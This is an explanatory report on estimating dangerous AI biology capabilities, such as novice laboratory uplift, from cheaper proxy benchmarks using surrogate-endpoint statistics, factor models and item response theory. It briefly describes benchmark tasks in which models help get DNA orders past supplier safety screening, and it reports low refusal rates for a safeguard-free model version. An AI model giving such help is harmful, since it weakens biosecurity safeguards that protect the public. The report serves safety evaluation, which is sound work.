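# Estimating dangerous AI capabilities from proxy benchmarks with joint latent-variable models

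## What is being estimated, and why from cheaper tests

Some AI abilities that matter a great deal for safety are very hard to test, such as the ability to help an untrained person carry out dangerous laboratory work. Evaluators (the developers, institutes and independent researchers who test AI systems) often estimate such an ability indirectly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a system can finish in hours and a computer can often score. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely benchmark scores track the ability. Statisticians, mostly in medicine, have spent decades developing ways to measure such relationships.

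The main reason to estimate dangerous capabilities is that developers release models much faster than researchers can run trials with people. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, counted 24 flagship models from seven large developers in 2025, about one every two weeks, and another 23 in the first half of 2026. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight weeks in a laboratory, some with language models and some without, for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Two new models came out during the study, and the results appeared the following February. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that a developer who reran a full human study at every stage of development could bring its evaluations to a halt and leave policymakers legislating for models already out of date. Developers' safety policies,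 which tie precautions to dangerous capabilities, rely on quick tests for the same reason.

Whatever their budget, experimenters also cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so even the most realistic trial uses a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one.

### The terms

The *target*, written z, is the capability or outcome that matters but is expensive to measure, such as how well novices do at a laboratory task when the AI system helps them. The *proxy* is a cheap benchmark whose score evaluators use to infer the target, such as a multiple-choice biology test scored by the share of questions the system answers correctly. To connect the two, the analyst assumes an unobserved *latent capability*, written θ (theta), that drives the system's scores on this benchmark and others like it.

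Much of this work tries to estimate *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with ordinary tools such as web search. Vaccaro and colleagues define it as the performance of people with the system divided by the performance of people without it. If 30 of 100 novices finish a task using web search, and 45 of another 100 finish it using web search and the system, the ratio is 1.5. If nobody succeeds without the system but somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning in itself, because the system has given people a capability they didn't have.

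A benchmark score measures only the system, while uplift also depends on who uses the system, how they use it and what they could have done without it. A very capable system gives little uplift on a task that people can already do with a search engine, and it may give little on a task that people fail because they lack manual skill. A high score in biology is therefore not enough to establish how much uplift a system gives.

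### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have long faced the same difficulty. A trial of a drug to prevent stroke has to wait for strokes, which are rare among a few hundred patients and may be years away. Researchers therefore often use a *surrogate endpoint*, a quicker measurement that stands in for the outcome of interest, as tumour size may stand in for survival. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives blood pressure as the accepted example. Lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit, but trials have amply shown that doing so reduces the risk of heart attack and stroke. The makers of a new blood-pressure drug therefore need only show that the drug lowers blood pressure.

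Measuring a surrogate can make a clinical trial much smaller and shorter. In a 1989 comparison reproduced in Molenberghs (2022), *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, a trial that counts strokes requires 25,000 patients and five years, while one that measures diastolic blood pressure requires 200 patients and one to two years. For heart attacks, a trial that counts deaths requires 4,000 patients and five years, while one that measures the share of blood the heart pumps out at each beat requires 30 patients and two to four weeks. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 45 percent of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 on the basis of a surrogate, according to its *Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints*.

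The FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* grades surrogates by the evidence behind them. A "candidate" surrogate is still being studied for its ability to predict benefit. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological rationale but too little clinical data, and can support early approval of a drug for a serious disease. A "validated" surrogate has strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit to patients. On this scale, a biology benchmark used to infer laboratory uplift would rank as a candidate.

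Even in medicine, surrogates are often used without strong evidence that they predict how treatments affect patients. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), an essay from the think tank Institute for Progress, cites a review of 37 surrogate markers for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of several studies) connecting a treatment's effect on the marker with its effect on patients. Only 3 of the other 15 showed consistently strong associations. The essay also reports that the time until a cancer grows or the patient dies predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer. The FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer based on that measure, and later studies found no effect on survival.

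### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known failure of a surrogate comes from cardiology. Many heart attack survivors have extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and these patients have a higher risk of sudden death. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes a plausible mechanism. An extra beat comes before the chamber has filled, so the heart pumps too little blood, and the disturbance can turn into fibrillation, an uncoordinated quivering that stops the circulation. A drug that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives. Encainide and flecainide did suppress them, and the FDA approved both. Molenberghs quotes an estimate that 500,000 people in the United States took them each year.

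The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing arrhythmias reduced deaths. By the end of March 1989, it had recruited 2,309 patients and tried them on encainide, flecainide or moricizine. One of the drugs suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 of them (75 percent). Only these patients entered the main comparison, which randomly assigned them to the active drug or a placebo, so every patient in it had already responded on the surrogate.

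The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) found that after ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0 percent). The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests, which doctors had hoped to prevent, numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final analysis, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, counted 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Investigators continued to test moricizine in a second trial, CAST II, which also ended early because of excess deaths and cardiac arrests, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a page from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

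The recordings of the patients' hearts correctly showed that the drugs had reduced extra beats, and extra beats are associated with a higher risk of death. The mistake was to infer that because patients with fewer extra beats live longer, a drug that removes extra beats makes patients live longer. As Molenberghs points out, a treatment can affect the final outcome through several mechanisms, some of which do not pass through the surrogate. A count of extra beats could not measure whatever else encainide and flecainide did to the heart. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) therefore urges caution whenever the data don't rule out that a treatment improves the surrogate but harms the patient.

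Surrogates can also miss a real effect. Molenberghs cites a trial of gamma interferon in chronic granulomatous disease, an immune disorder. The drug had no effect on the surrogate, which was the killing of bacteria, but it cut the rate of recurrent serious infections by about two thirds. This pattern is more worrying for an evaluator of dangerous capabilities, because a benchmark score could similarly stay flat while the help a system gives to novices grows.

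### Four ideas from statistics

A *latent variable* is a quantity that can't be measured directly, so statisticians estimate it from the results it influences. Physical fitness is an example. A doctor can time a run, count press-ups and take a resting pulse, and the results tend to be correlated because fitness affects all of them. An AI system's latent capability is the same kind of quantity. Treating it as a single number is an assumption that can fail, just as a strong swimmer can be a poor runner.

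Someone who steps on a bathroom scale three times may read 70.2, 69.8 and 70.4 kilograms. The differences are *measurement error*, and averaging more readings reduces it. Benchmark scores have the same kind of error because the questions are a sample of those that could have been asked. A system that would get 70 percent right over an endless supply of similar questions will typically score about 3 percentage points above or below that on a test of 200, and about 1 point above or below on a test of 2,000. Averaging doesn't correct a scale that always reads two kilograms too high. Similarly, if a benchmark's questions have leaked into a system's training data, adding more leaked questions makes the score more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

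The *correlation* between two quantities is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely they follow a straight line together. Among adults, height has a high positive correlation with shoe size and a correlation near zero with the last digit of a telephone number. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.7 accounts for 49 percent. A correlation may not hold when someone changes one of the quantities directly. A barometer's reading is correlated with the coming weather, but turning the needle by hand does not change the weather. Similarly, the CAST drugs suppressed extra heartbeats but did not reduce deaths.

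A *prediction interval* is a range that will contain the next single result with a stated probability, say 95 percent. A commuter who has timed 250 trips to work may know the average, 30 minutes, to within half a minute, but tomorrow's trip can still take anywhere from 22 to 38 minutes. Timing more trips would hardly narrow that range. An evaluator with a new AI system has the same problem, because the decision concerns that one system, and the average over systems with similar scores is only a guide to its capability.

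That interval stays wide unless the correlation is very high. Suppose the latent capability θ and the target z both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, with correlation ρ (rho). Even if we knew θ exactly, the spread in z would still be √(1 − ρ²) times its original spread. That factor is 0.87 for a correlation of 0.5, 0.71 for 0.7, and 0.44 for 0.9. So with a correlation of 0.7, which most people would call strong, the prediction interval is still 71 percent as wide as it would be with no benchmark.

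### Two separate questions

In their barest form, the assumptions behind a proxy estimate fit in two lines, where x is the benchmark score on a suitable scale:

x = θ + e

z = α + βθ + u

The term e is the measurement error in the score. The constants α and β convert the capability into the units of the target, and u is everything in the target that the capability does not account for. In the laboratory example, u includes whether novices ask the system the right questions and whether they can carry out its instructions by hand.

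The proxies measure the latent capability with a precision that depends on e, which an evaluator can shrink cheaply by adding more questions and benchmarks. Adding them does not reduce u, which determines how closely the capability tracks the target. An evaluator can estimate the size of u only from systems on which both the proxies and the target have been measured, and each such system requires a trial.

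Measuring a proxy precisely does not show how strongly it is related to the outcome. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) studied when a company can release a change to an AI product based on offline tests, without a live experiment on users. One illustration uses 183 old experiments with news headlines. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often readers clicked. Both measurements were good, with a reliability (the share of variance that is not measurement error) of 0.93 for differences in the ratings and 0.74 for differences in clicks. Yet after a correction for the remaining error, differences in the ratings accounted for about 2 percent of the variance in the differences in clicks. This weak relationship is not very surprising, because clarity and clicks are different things, and a better-matched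 test might have predicted clicks better.

Molenberghs gives a formula for medical trials that similarly separates the sources of uncertainty when researchers predict a treatment's effect on the true outcome in a new trial from its effect on the surrogate. One source is error in measuring the surrogate effect in that trial, and another is having only a limited number of earlier trials from which to learn the relation between the two effects. More data reduce both, but a third source remains however much data anyone collects. It equals (1 − R²) times the variance of the true effects across trials, where R² is the squared correlation between effects on the surrogate and effects on the outcome. For dangerous AI capabilities, uncertainty about the relation is also large, because so few systems have been tested in trials with people.

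A *joint model*, or shared-parameter model, fits both lines together, so uncertainty about θ carries over into the estimate of z. Biostatisticians developed the full method for medical data, and published work on AI has so far mostly supplied parts of it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes a scale of general capability on which OpenAI's o3 model stands at 147.1, with a 90 percent interval from 145.3 to 148.5. This scale measures θ but does not include a dangerous target. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from a weighted sum of benchmark scores and keeping human trials for spot checks and for systems whose predicted uplift crosses a threshold, but they do not fit the equation to data. Schultzberg separates noise from the strength of the link, but for changes to consumer products. Trials like that of Hong and colleagues measure something close to the target. However,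 participants in that trial could switch freely among models from three developers, so it gives one result for a mixture of systems, while a joint model would need a result for each system.

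## Choosing the target and the proxy benchmarks

An evaluator who wants to predict a dangerous capability from benchmarks has to define it precisely enough for two teams to measure the same thing. Published uplift studies rarely define it that precisely. In the public results that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, the uplift reported for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet varies widely. The model's system card (the report a developer publishes with a release) gives an uplift of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire bioweapons. A later card gives 1.5 for a task with the same description, and another gives 1.32 for reconstructing a virus. Chance may explain some of the spread, but Vaccaro and colleagues list no sample size for any of the three trials, so outsiders can't tell how much.

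### Writing the target down

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, set out the choices that a full definition involves. Participants in their study planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks on paper. For biology, participants needed at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology, but could not have a degree in the life sciences. The plan had to cover the steps from obtaining materials to using the weapon, in a scenario with at least 100 casualties. The comparison group had an ordinary search engine. Specialists who did not know which group had written a plan rated its accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and estimated the probability that each step would succeed.

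The study also measured separately how much the model helped people write a plan from scratch and how much it helped them improve an existing one. To measure the first, the researchers compared the plans of people who had the model from the start with the first-day plans of people working without it. To measure the second, they had one group plan without the model on the first day and revise with it on the second. No group revised without the model, so the second measurement also includes whatever people gain from another day's work. Isolating the model's contribution would require such a group.

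A plan that specialists rate highly may still fail in the laboratory. Other researchers have chosen targets closer to practice, though the closer the target, the more it costs to measure. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices using language models with novices using only the internet on biology tasks done at a computer. Hong and colleagues studied novices in a real laboratory. A system might help a great deal with a plan and very little with the laboratory work, so a link estimated for one target does not carry over to another.

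The definition also has to specify which version of the system people use. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, compared versions of an OpenAI model in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). An early version without its external safety filters refused only 2.1 percent of requests in a test about evading DNA-order screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them, as did every version with the full safeguards. SecureBio leaves refused answers out of its knowledge scores, so they measure what the model can do when it answers. If the target is the help an ordinary user gets, those scores will overstate it.

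A usable definition of the target might compare what share of adults in two similar groups finish a specified harmless laboratory task within eight weeks. The adults in both groups would have taken one university biology course and have no laboratory training. One group would use web search and a named system with its safeguards switched off, and the other would use web search only.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a group in which the AI system attempts the task alone. If the system does as well alone as people do with its help, those people may just be passing on its output, and a benchmark that tests the system by itself is probably a good proxy. If people with the system do much better than either alone, part of the result comes from how they work together, which a test of the system alone won't measure.

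### The uplift ratio when few people succeed without help

The uplift ratio, U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI, is easy to read and has no units, but it becomes unstable when performance without AI is close to zero. Suppose 1 percent of novices can do a task unaided and 5 percent can do it with a system, so the true ratio is 5. In a comparison group of 100 unaided novices, there is a 37 percent chance that nobody succeeds, a 37 percent chance that exactly one does, and an 18 percent chance that exactly two do. If 5 of 100 succeed with the system, the estimated ratio in these three cases will be infinite, 5 or 2.5.

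In this example, some novices could already do the task, but the infinite ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning of a new capability would still appear more than a third of the time. The reliability of the warning depends on how strong the evidence is that the true baseline is zero, and even no successes among 100 people would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3 percent.

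A high baseline limits how large the ratio U can be. A success rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so with a baseline of 25 percent, U can be at most 4. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, noticed this problem in Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times an internet baseline of 25 percent, which would require a score of 125 percent. That threshold could make sense if the scale had no upper limit, but Anthropic had not published the scale's range. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest making trials large enough to detect a ratio of 5, which is possible for success rates only if the baseline is 20 percent or lower.

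Evaluators can avoid most of these difficulties by reporting the two success rates and their difference along with the ratio. A joint model doesn't need to divide the rates, because it can take the number of successes in each group as data and treat the underlying rates as unknown. A count of zero then needs no special handling.

### Novices or experts

Developers' policies mostly concern people with limited training. OpenAI's policy refers to novices, and Anthropic's threshold refers to people with basic technical backgrounds. The main argument for this choice is that far more people have taken a biology course than have worked in a virology laboratory, so a system that supplies the missing expertise could greatly increase the number of people able to do harm. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* points out that a virologist with a doctorate could use their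 expertise to make weapons, and that models are approaching the same level.

The argument for studying experts is that an attack requires more than knowledge. Ho and Berg describe the objections of sceptics of novice uplift, who stress that laboratory work takes physical skill, learned by doing, and equipment that is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. A chatbot provides neither, but a trained biologist may already have both and lack only a piece of knowledge that the chatbot can supply. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares this to a ladder. Each person starts with some rungs in place, AI adds others, and the remaining gaps determine how far that person still is from causing harm.

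Ho and Berg think the sceptics may overstate the physical obstacles. Expert virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above other difficulties, and many people already have access to suitable equipment. They also mention the argument that language models may mainly spread existing abilities to more people, while specialised biological design tools may do more to increase the worst possible harm, which would be a reason to focus on experts.

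The answer to this dispute can depend on the measure used. Suppose a system raises novices' success rate from 1 to 5 percent and trained biologists' from 40 to 60 percent. It multiplies the novices' rate by 5 and the biologists' by only 1.5, but it adds 4 successes per 100 attempts by novices and 20 per 100 by biologists. Novices would account for more of the extra successes only if they made more than five times as many attempts. Nobody has good figures for how many people in either group would try, so we can't tell from a trial which group matters more. An evaluator who cares about both has two targets, each with its own trials and possibly its own best proxies. For instance, a test of textbook knowledge may be a worse proxy for the help a system gives trained biologists, because it covers things they already know.

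### Four kinds of biology benchmark

Ho and Berg surveyed the biological evaluations of eight developers for Epoch AI in June 2025. Public benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's, and three of them were the most common:

- The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, 1,273 of them in biology.
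- LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests skills that a laboratory assistant needs, such as reading figures, working with DNA sequences and checking protocols (the written instructions for experiments).
- The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio, asks how to fix problems in complex virology experiments, often with an image. The question writers tried to choose problems whose answers are not on the internet.

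Ho and Berg consider VCT substantially more informative about real risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench, because its questions require practical know-how that would matter for producing animal viruses. WMDP's questions often resemble a science quiz, possibly because its designers wanted a way to test methods for making models forget hazardous information. LAB-Bench is closer to everyday laboratory work, but it covers general biology and draws on published material. In one part, the question writers put an error into a public protocol and ask the system to find it. Real errors may look different, and an attacker could use the correct public version.

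The laboratory trial supports testing practical advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined participants' conversations and found that mid-2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice. A benchmark that checks whether a system gives correct advice about experiments therefore measures one thing that held those novices back.

Agentic benchmarks test whether a system can use software tools to carry out a task with many steps, without a person directing each one. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) has three such tasks: designing pieces of DNA that fit together, getting DNA orders past a supplier's safety screening, and programming a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. When the robot task was tested in a real laboratory, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the instructions, a person ran them and passed back any error messages, and the robot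 assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. This is good evidence that the robot benchmark measures an ability that carries over to a real laboratory. But the robot did the handling that a novice would have to do by hand, so the benchmark is closer to automated laboratory work than to the novice target.

The table gives recent scores, or the nearest available ones, and an estimate of how much room each benchmark has left.

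| Benchmark | Closeness to novice laboratory work | Scores | Room left | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Low: textbook knowledge | About 87% for OpenAI's o1, an older model; experts 60% | Very little | AI Frontiers |
| LAB-Bench | Moderate: general laboratory skills | Largely saturated by June 2025 | Little | Ho and Berg |
| VCT | Higher: troubleshooting advice | About 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra; experts about 22% | Considerable | SecureBio |
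| ABC-Bench | Mixed: real tasks, but no novice | Perfect scores on two of three tasks; experts 20% to 33% | Mainly the screening task | Liu and colleagues |

ABC-Bench scores rose quickly. In an earlier version of *ABC-Bench*, the best model averaged 53 percent across the three tasks. By the 2026 version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got the robot task right in all ten runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did the same on DNA design. Scores on the screening task are lower and harder to obtain. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every sample, so an evaluator needs access to versions without safeguards to score them on this task.

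Even for VCT, Ho and Berg find high scores much harder to interpret than low ones, because a high-scoring model has passed only the part of the problem that fits into a question. A model that does badly on these benchmarks probably adds little risk, since it lacks knowledge that an attacker would need. This inference holds only if the test brought out the model's full ability, which refusals or poor prompting can hide.

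Evaluators also need scores for many systems tested under the same conditions on each benchmark, and published scores often don't provide this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports from three developers, all of which included some variation of VCT, and found that they gave different details. Ho and Berg add that, apart from saturated public benchmarks, outsiders rarely know how one developer's model performs on another developer's test. A team building a joint model will usually have to rerun the benchmarks itself.

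### Saturation

A benchmark saturates when the leading systems all score so close to its maximum that their scores no longer show which is more capable. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this for RAND, a US research institute, in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*. To learn what benchmark data can reveal about new AI capabilities, they combined a scheme for interpreting the tasks with item response theory, a family of models that gives each question a difficulty and a discrimination (how sharply it separates stronger systems from weaker ones). They found that many tasks are no longer informative, but that a frontier of tasks still separates the models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, are relevant to real-world risks.

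The standard item response equation shows why tasks stop being informative. A system with capability θ answers a question correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a its discrimination. Take a = 1 and two systems one unit of capability apart. On a question whose difficulty matches the weaker system, they succeed 50 and 73 percent of the time, a gap of 23 points. On a question four units easier, they succeed 98.2 and 99.3 percent of the time, and the gap is 1.1 points. With 200 questions of the easier kind, the weaker system would tie or win about one time in five.

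Statisticians measure how much a question contributes to an estimate of θ by its information, a²p(1 − p). Information is highest when p is one half and falls almost to zero when a system nearly always succeeds or fails. A question that a system gets right 98 percent of the time gives about a thirteenth as much information as one it gets right half the time. Adding easy questions is therefore an inefficient way to compare strong systems.

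Ellison and colleagues' finding about recent gains needs careful interpretation, because once models answer the easy questions correctly, any further gains have to come on the difficult ones. It matters more for safety that these difficult tasks appear relevant to real harm, but item response theory can't measure that relevance. It identifies tasks that separate one system from another, and a task could do this very well while having little to do with the target. Checking relevance requires results from people who attempt the target task with the systems.

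A saturated task may also still separate strong from weak very well among older systems. Most systems with measured targets are older, because trials with people take so long. An evaluator who drops every saturated benchmark may therefore lose the best measurements of those systems, but old benchmarks alone cannot place the new system that the decision is about. A good set of proxies covers a wide range of difficulty, with enough overlap to compare old systems with new ones.

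*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found a suitable spread of difficulty across benchmarks in four domains. Later models approached saturation on the easier benchmarks, but the harder ones could still measure them. The study also had to discard six faulty tasks from a set of 125. Faulty questions lower the highest score a capable system can reach, so a benchmark can saturate well below 100 percent.

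New biology benchmarks keep adding difficult tasks. In *BixBench3* (2026), agents reconstruct the analysis in a published study from raw data, averaging 67 gigabytes per task. It has only 20 tasks, but they require 138 outputs in total. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces BioBasicsBench, with 100 routine tasks in which an agent interprets raw experimental results. OpenAI argues that tests built on figures chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity and failed experiments of daily laboratory work. BioBasicsBench looks closer to the novice target, since novices often get ambiguous or failed results. Neither benchmark can help estimate a link until someone runs it on the older systems that people have used in trials.

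### Training compute as a proxy

The amount of computation used to train a model is even easier to obtain than a benchmark score, and it has no maximum. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put this gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to produce today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year from now and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. A fixed compute threshold would therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models each year. Compute can still help identify models that deserve a closer look, but a joint model that includes it has to let the relation between compute and capability change over time.

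### From a harmless task to a dangerous one

After predicting performance on a harmless laboratory task, evaluators still have to judge how well that task represents the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a method for this, which they present as an example for others to develop.

Each task gets 18 scores. Four describe the thinking involved, such as complexity and expertise. Six describe fields of knowledge, four describe resources, and four describe risk, such as how easily others could detect the activity. A weighted formula turns the scores of two tasks into a similarity S. Researchers then measure uplift on pairs of tasks, see how well one predicts the other, and fit a curve that gives the probability that a pair with similarity S is "valid", meaning that its correlation reaches a minimum:

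P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β₀ − β₁S))

In their example, the harmless task is to design a protocol for making a benign protein, and the dangerous one is to draft a plan for acquiring dual-use biological materials. Their similarity is 0.78. With the assumed values β₀ = 0.75 and β₁ = 1.59, the curve gives an 88 percent probability that the pair is valid. But it also gives 68 percent at a similarity of zero, so most of that confidence comes from the assumed value of β₀. The similarity may also be less impressive than it looks, because under ordinary cosine similarity, a common measure of the same general kind, two tasks with 18 random scores each between 0 and 1 would have an average similarity of about 0.75.

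Real data could replace the assumed values if the protocol were changed. The protocol calculates one correlation across all the pairs of tasks, but the curve depends on whether each pair passes. To find out, researchers would have to measure uplift on both tasks in a pair with several AI systems. They could do this only for dangerous-looking tasks that are safe enough to test, and would still have to extrapolate to tasks that are unsafe to test.

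Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a minimum correlation of 0.25, based on standards in behavioural science. At that correlation, one task would account for about 6 percent of the variance in the other (0.25² = 0.0625), and the prediction interval would be 97 percent as wide as with no proxy. Their main text gives a stricter example, an R² above 0.25 on new data, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.5.

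Suppose that the most dangerous tenth of systems need special precautions, and that a system scores one standard deviation below average on the proxy. Assuming normal distributions, if the correlation is 0.25, the suggested minimum, this score lowers the probability that the system is in that tenth from 10 percent to 5.7 percent, which leaves more than half of the original risk. With a correlation of 0.5 the probability falls to 2.0 percent, and with 0.7 it falls to 0.3 percent.

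Chaining the two inferences also weakens the prediction. Suppose a benchmark correlates at 0.7 with the harmless task, the harmless task correlates at 0.5 with the dangerous task, and the benchmark carries no other information about the dangerous task. The benchmark's correlation with the dangerous task is then 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so it would account for about 12 percent of the variance in the dangerous capability. If the correlation between the two tasks were the suggested minimum of 0.25 instead of 0.5, the benchmark would account for about 3 percent.

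## Putting several benchmarks on one capability scale

A plain average of benchmark scores gives a noisy test as much weight as a precise one, and averages aren't comparable between systems that took different tests. Measurement models avoid both problems. They use equations to describe how a latent capability produces the scores, so an analyst can estimate the capability from the scores and calculate how uncertain the estimate is.

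### The linear factor model

The simplest measurement model is the linear factor model, which psychologists developed to study human test scores. For each benchmark k it assumes

y_k = λ_k θ + e_k

This equation extends the earlier x = θ + e to several benchmarks. The score on benchmark k is y_k, and λ_k (lambda) is the benchmark's loading, which measures how strongly the score depends on the capability. The error e_k also includes effects specific to that benchmark, such as an answer format that a system handles badly.

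To standardise the scores in this equation, the analyst subtracts the average score of a reference set of systems and divides by the standard deviation of that set's scores (their typical distance from the average). An average system then scores 0 on every benchmark, and a system one standard deviation above average scores 1. If θ also has a variance of 1, each score's variance of 1 is the sum of a part due to the capability and a part due to error. For a benchmark with a loading of 0.9, the capability accounts for 0.9² = 0.81 of the variance and error accounts for the other 0.19.

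The model also assumes that errors on different benchmarks are independent, so the capability is the only reason systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on another. The correlation between two benchmarks then equals the product of their loadings, and the analyst can find the loadings without observing θ. Suppose benchmarks A and B correlate at 0.72, A and C at 0.63, and B and C at 0.56. The square of A's loading is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C.

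With three benchmarks, the three correlations between them are just enough to determine the three loadings, so no data remain to test the model. Ten benchmarks have 45 correlations and only ten loadings, so the analyst can test the model. It will fit poorly if one capability and independent errors can't reproduce all 45 correlations.

### A worked example

In a made-up example, a new system scores 0.5 on benchmarks A and B and 0.4 on benchmark C. Before looking at the scores, the analyst assumes that the system comes from a population like the reference set, in which θ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

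The calculation uses precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. The population assumption contributes a precision of 1, and each benchmark adds λ²/ψ, where ψ (psi) is its error variance. Each benchmark also adds λy/ψ to a weighted total of the scores.

| Benchmark | Loading λ | Error variance ψ | Score y | Precision λ²/ψ | Weighted score λy/ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 4.26 | 2.37 |
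| B | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 1.78 | 1.11 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Sum | | | | 7.00 | 4.03 |

The total precision is 1 + 7.00 = 8.00, so the variance of θ given the scores is 1/8.00 = 0.125. The estimate of θ is 4.03/8.00 = 0.50, which puts the system half a standard deviation above the average of the reference set. Benchmark A has more than three times the weight of benchmark C because A's score contains much less error.

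The variance of θ was 1 before the test and is 0.125 after it, so the reliability is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. That is high by the usual standards of testing, but the 95 percent interval for θ still runs from −0.19 to 1.20. Benchmark A alone would give a reliability of 0.81. Adding ten more benchmarks like C to the original three would raise the reliability from 0.875 to 0.94.

The assumption about the population pulls every estimate towards 0. This improves accuracy for an ordinary system, because a high score is partly luck, but it understates the capability of a system far ahead of the reference set. For example, a system with a true θ of 3 that scored exactly as the model predicts would get an estimate of 2.6. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often assess such systems, so they need a reference set that includes recent systems, or a weaker assumption about the population.

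The assumption of independent errors also matters. If an analyst entered the score on benchmark A twice, as though it came from two separate tests, the calculated reliability would rise from 0.875 to 0.92 without any new information. Overlapping benchmarks inflate the calculated reliability in the same way, but to a lesser degree. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that, under its own method, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

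### From straight lines to S-curves

A straight line eventually predicts scores above 100 percent, so models for AI benchmarks mostly take the S-shaped curve that item response theory uses for single questions and apply it to the average score on a whole benchmark. D is now the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a system scores 50 percent, and α (alpha) is its slope, which corresponds to a question's discrimination. A little algebra turns the curve back into a straight line:

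log(score / (1 − score)) = α(θ − D)

The slope therefore does the same work as the loading in the linear model.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on its capability scale. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. Between capabilities of 140 and 150, the expected score rises from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI but only from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML, so ARC-AGI is better at separating systems close to that difficulty. WeirdML remains useful over a wider range, because a system needs about 35 points of capability to go from 20 to 80 percent on it, compared with about 13 on ARC-AGI.

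The curve runs from 0 to 100 percent, but scores on real benchmarks often cover a narrower range. Someone who guesses on a four-option test scores about 25 percent, and nobody can legitimately reach 100 percent if some of the answer keys are wrong. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index rescales each benchmark's scores so that guessing counts as 0 and the highest attainable score counts as 1. On a four-option test with no errors, 62.5 percent becomes (62.5 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 50 percent. The original version of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, had errors in 43 percent of the problems in its three easier tiers, so the highest attainable score there was 57 percent, and a score of 40 percent becomes 40/57, or about 70 percent.

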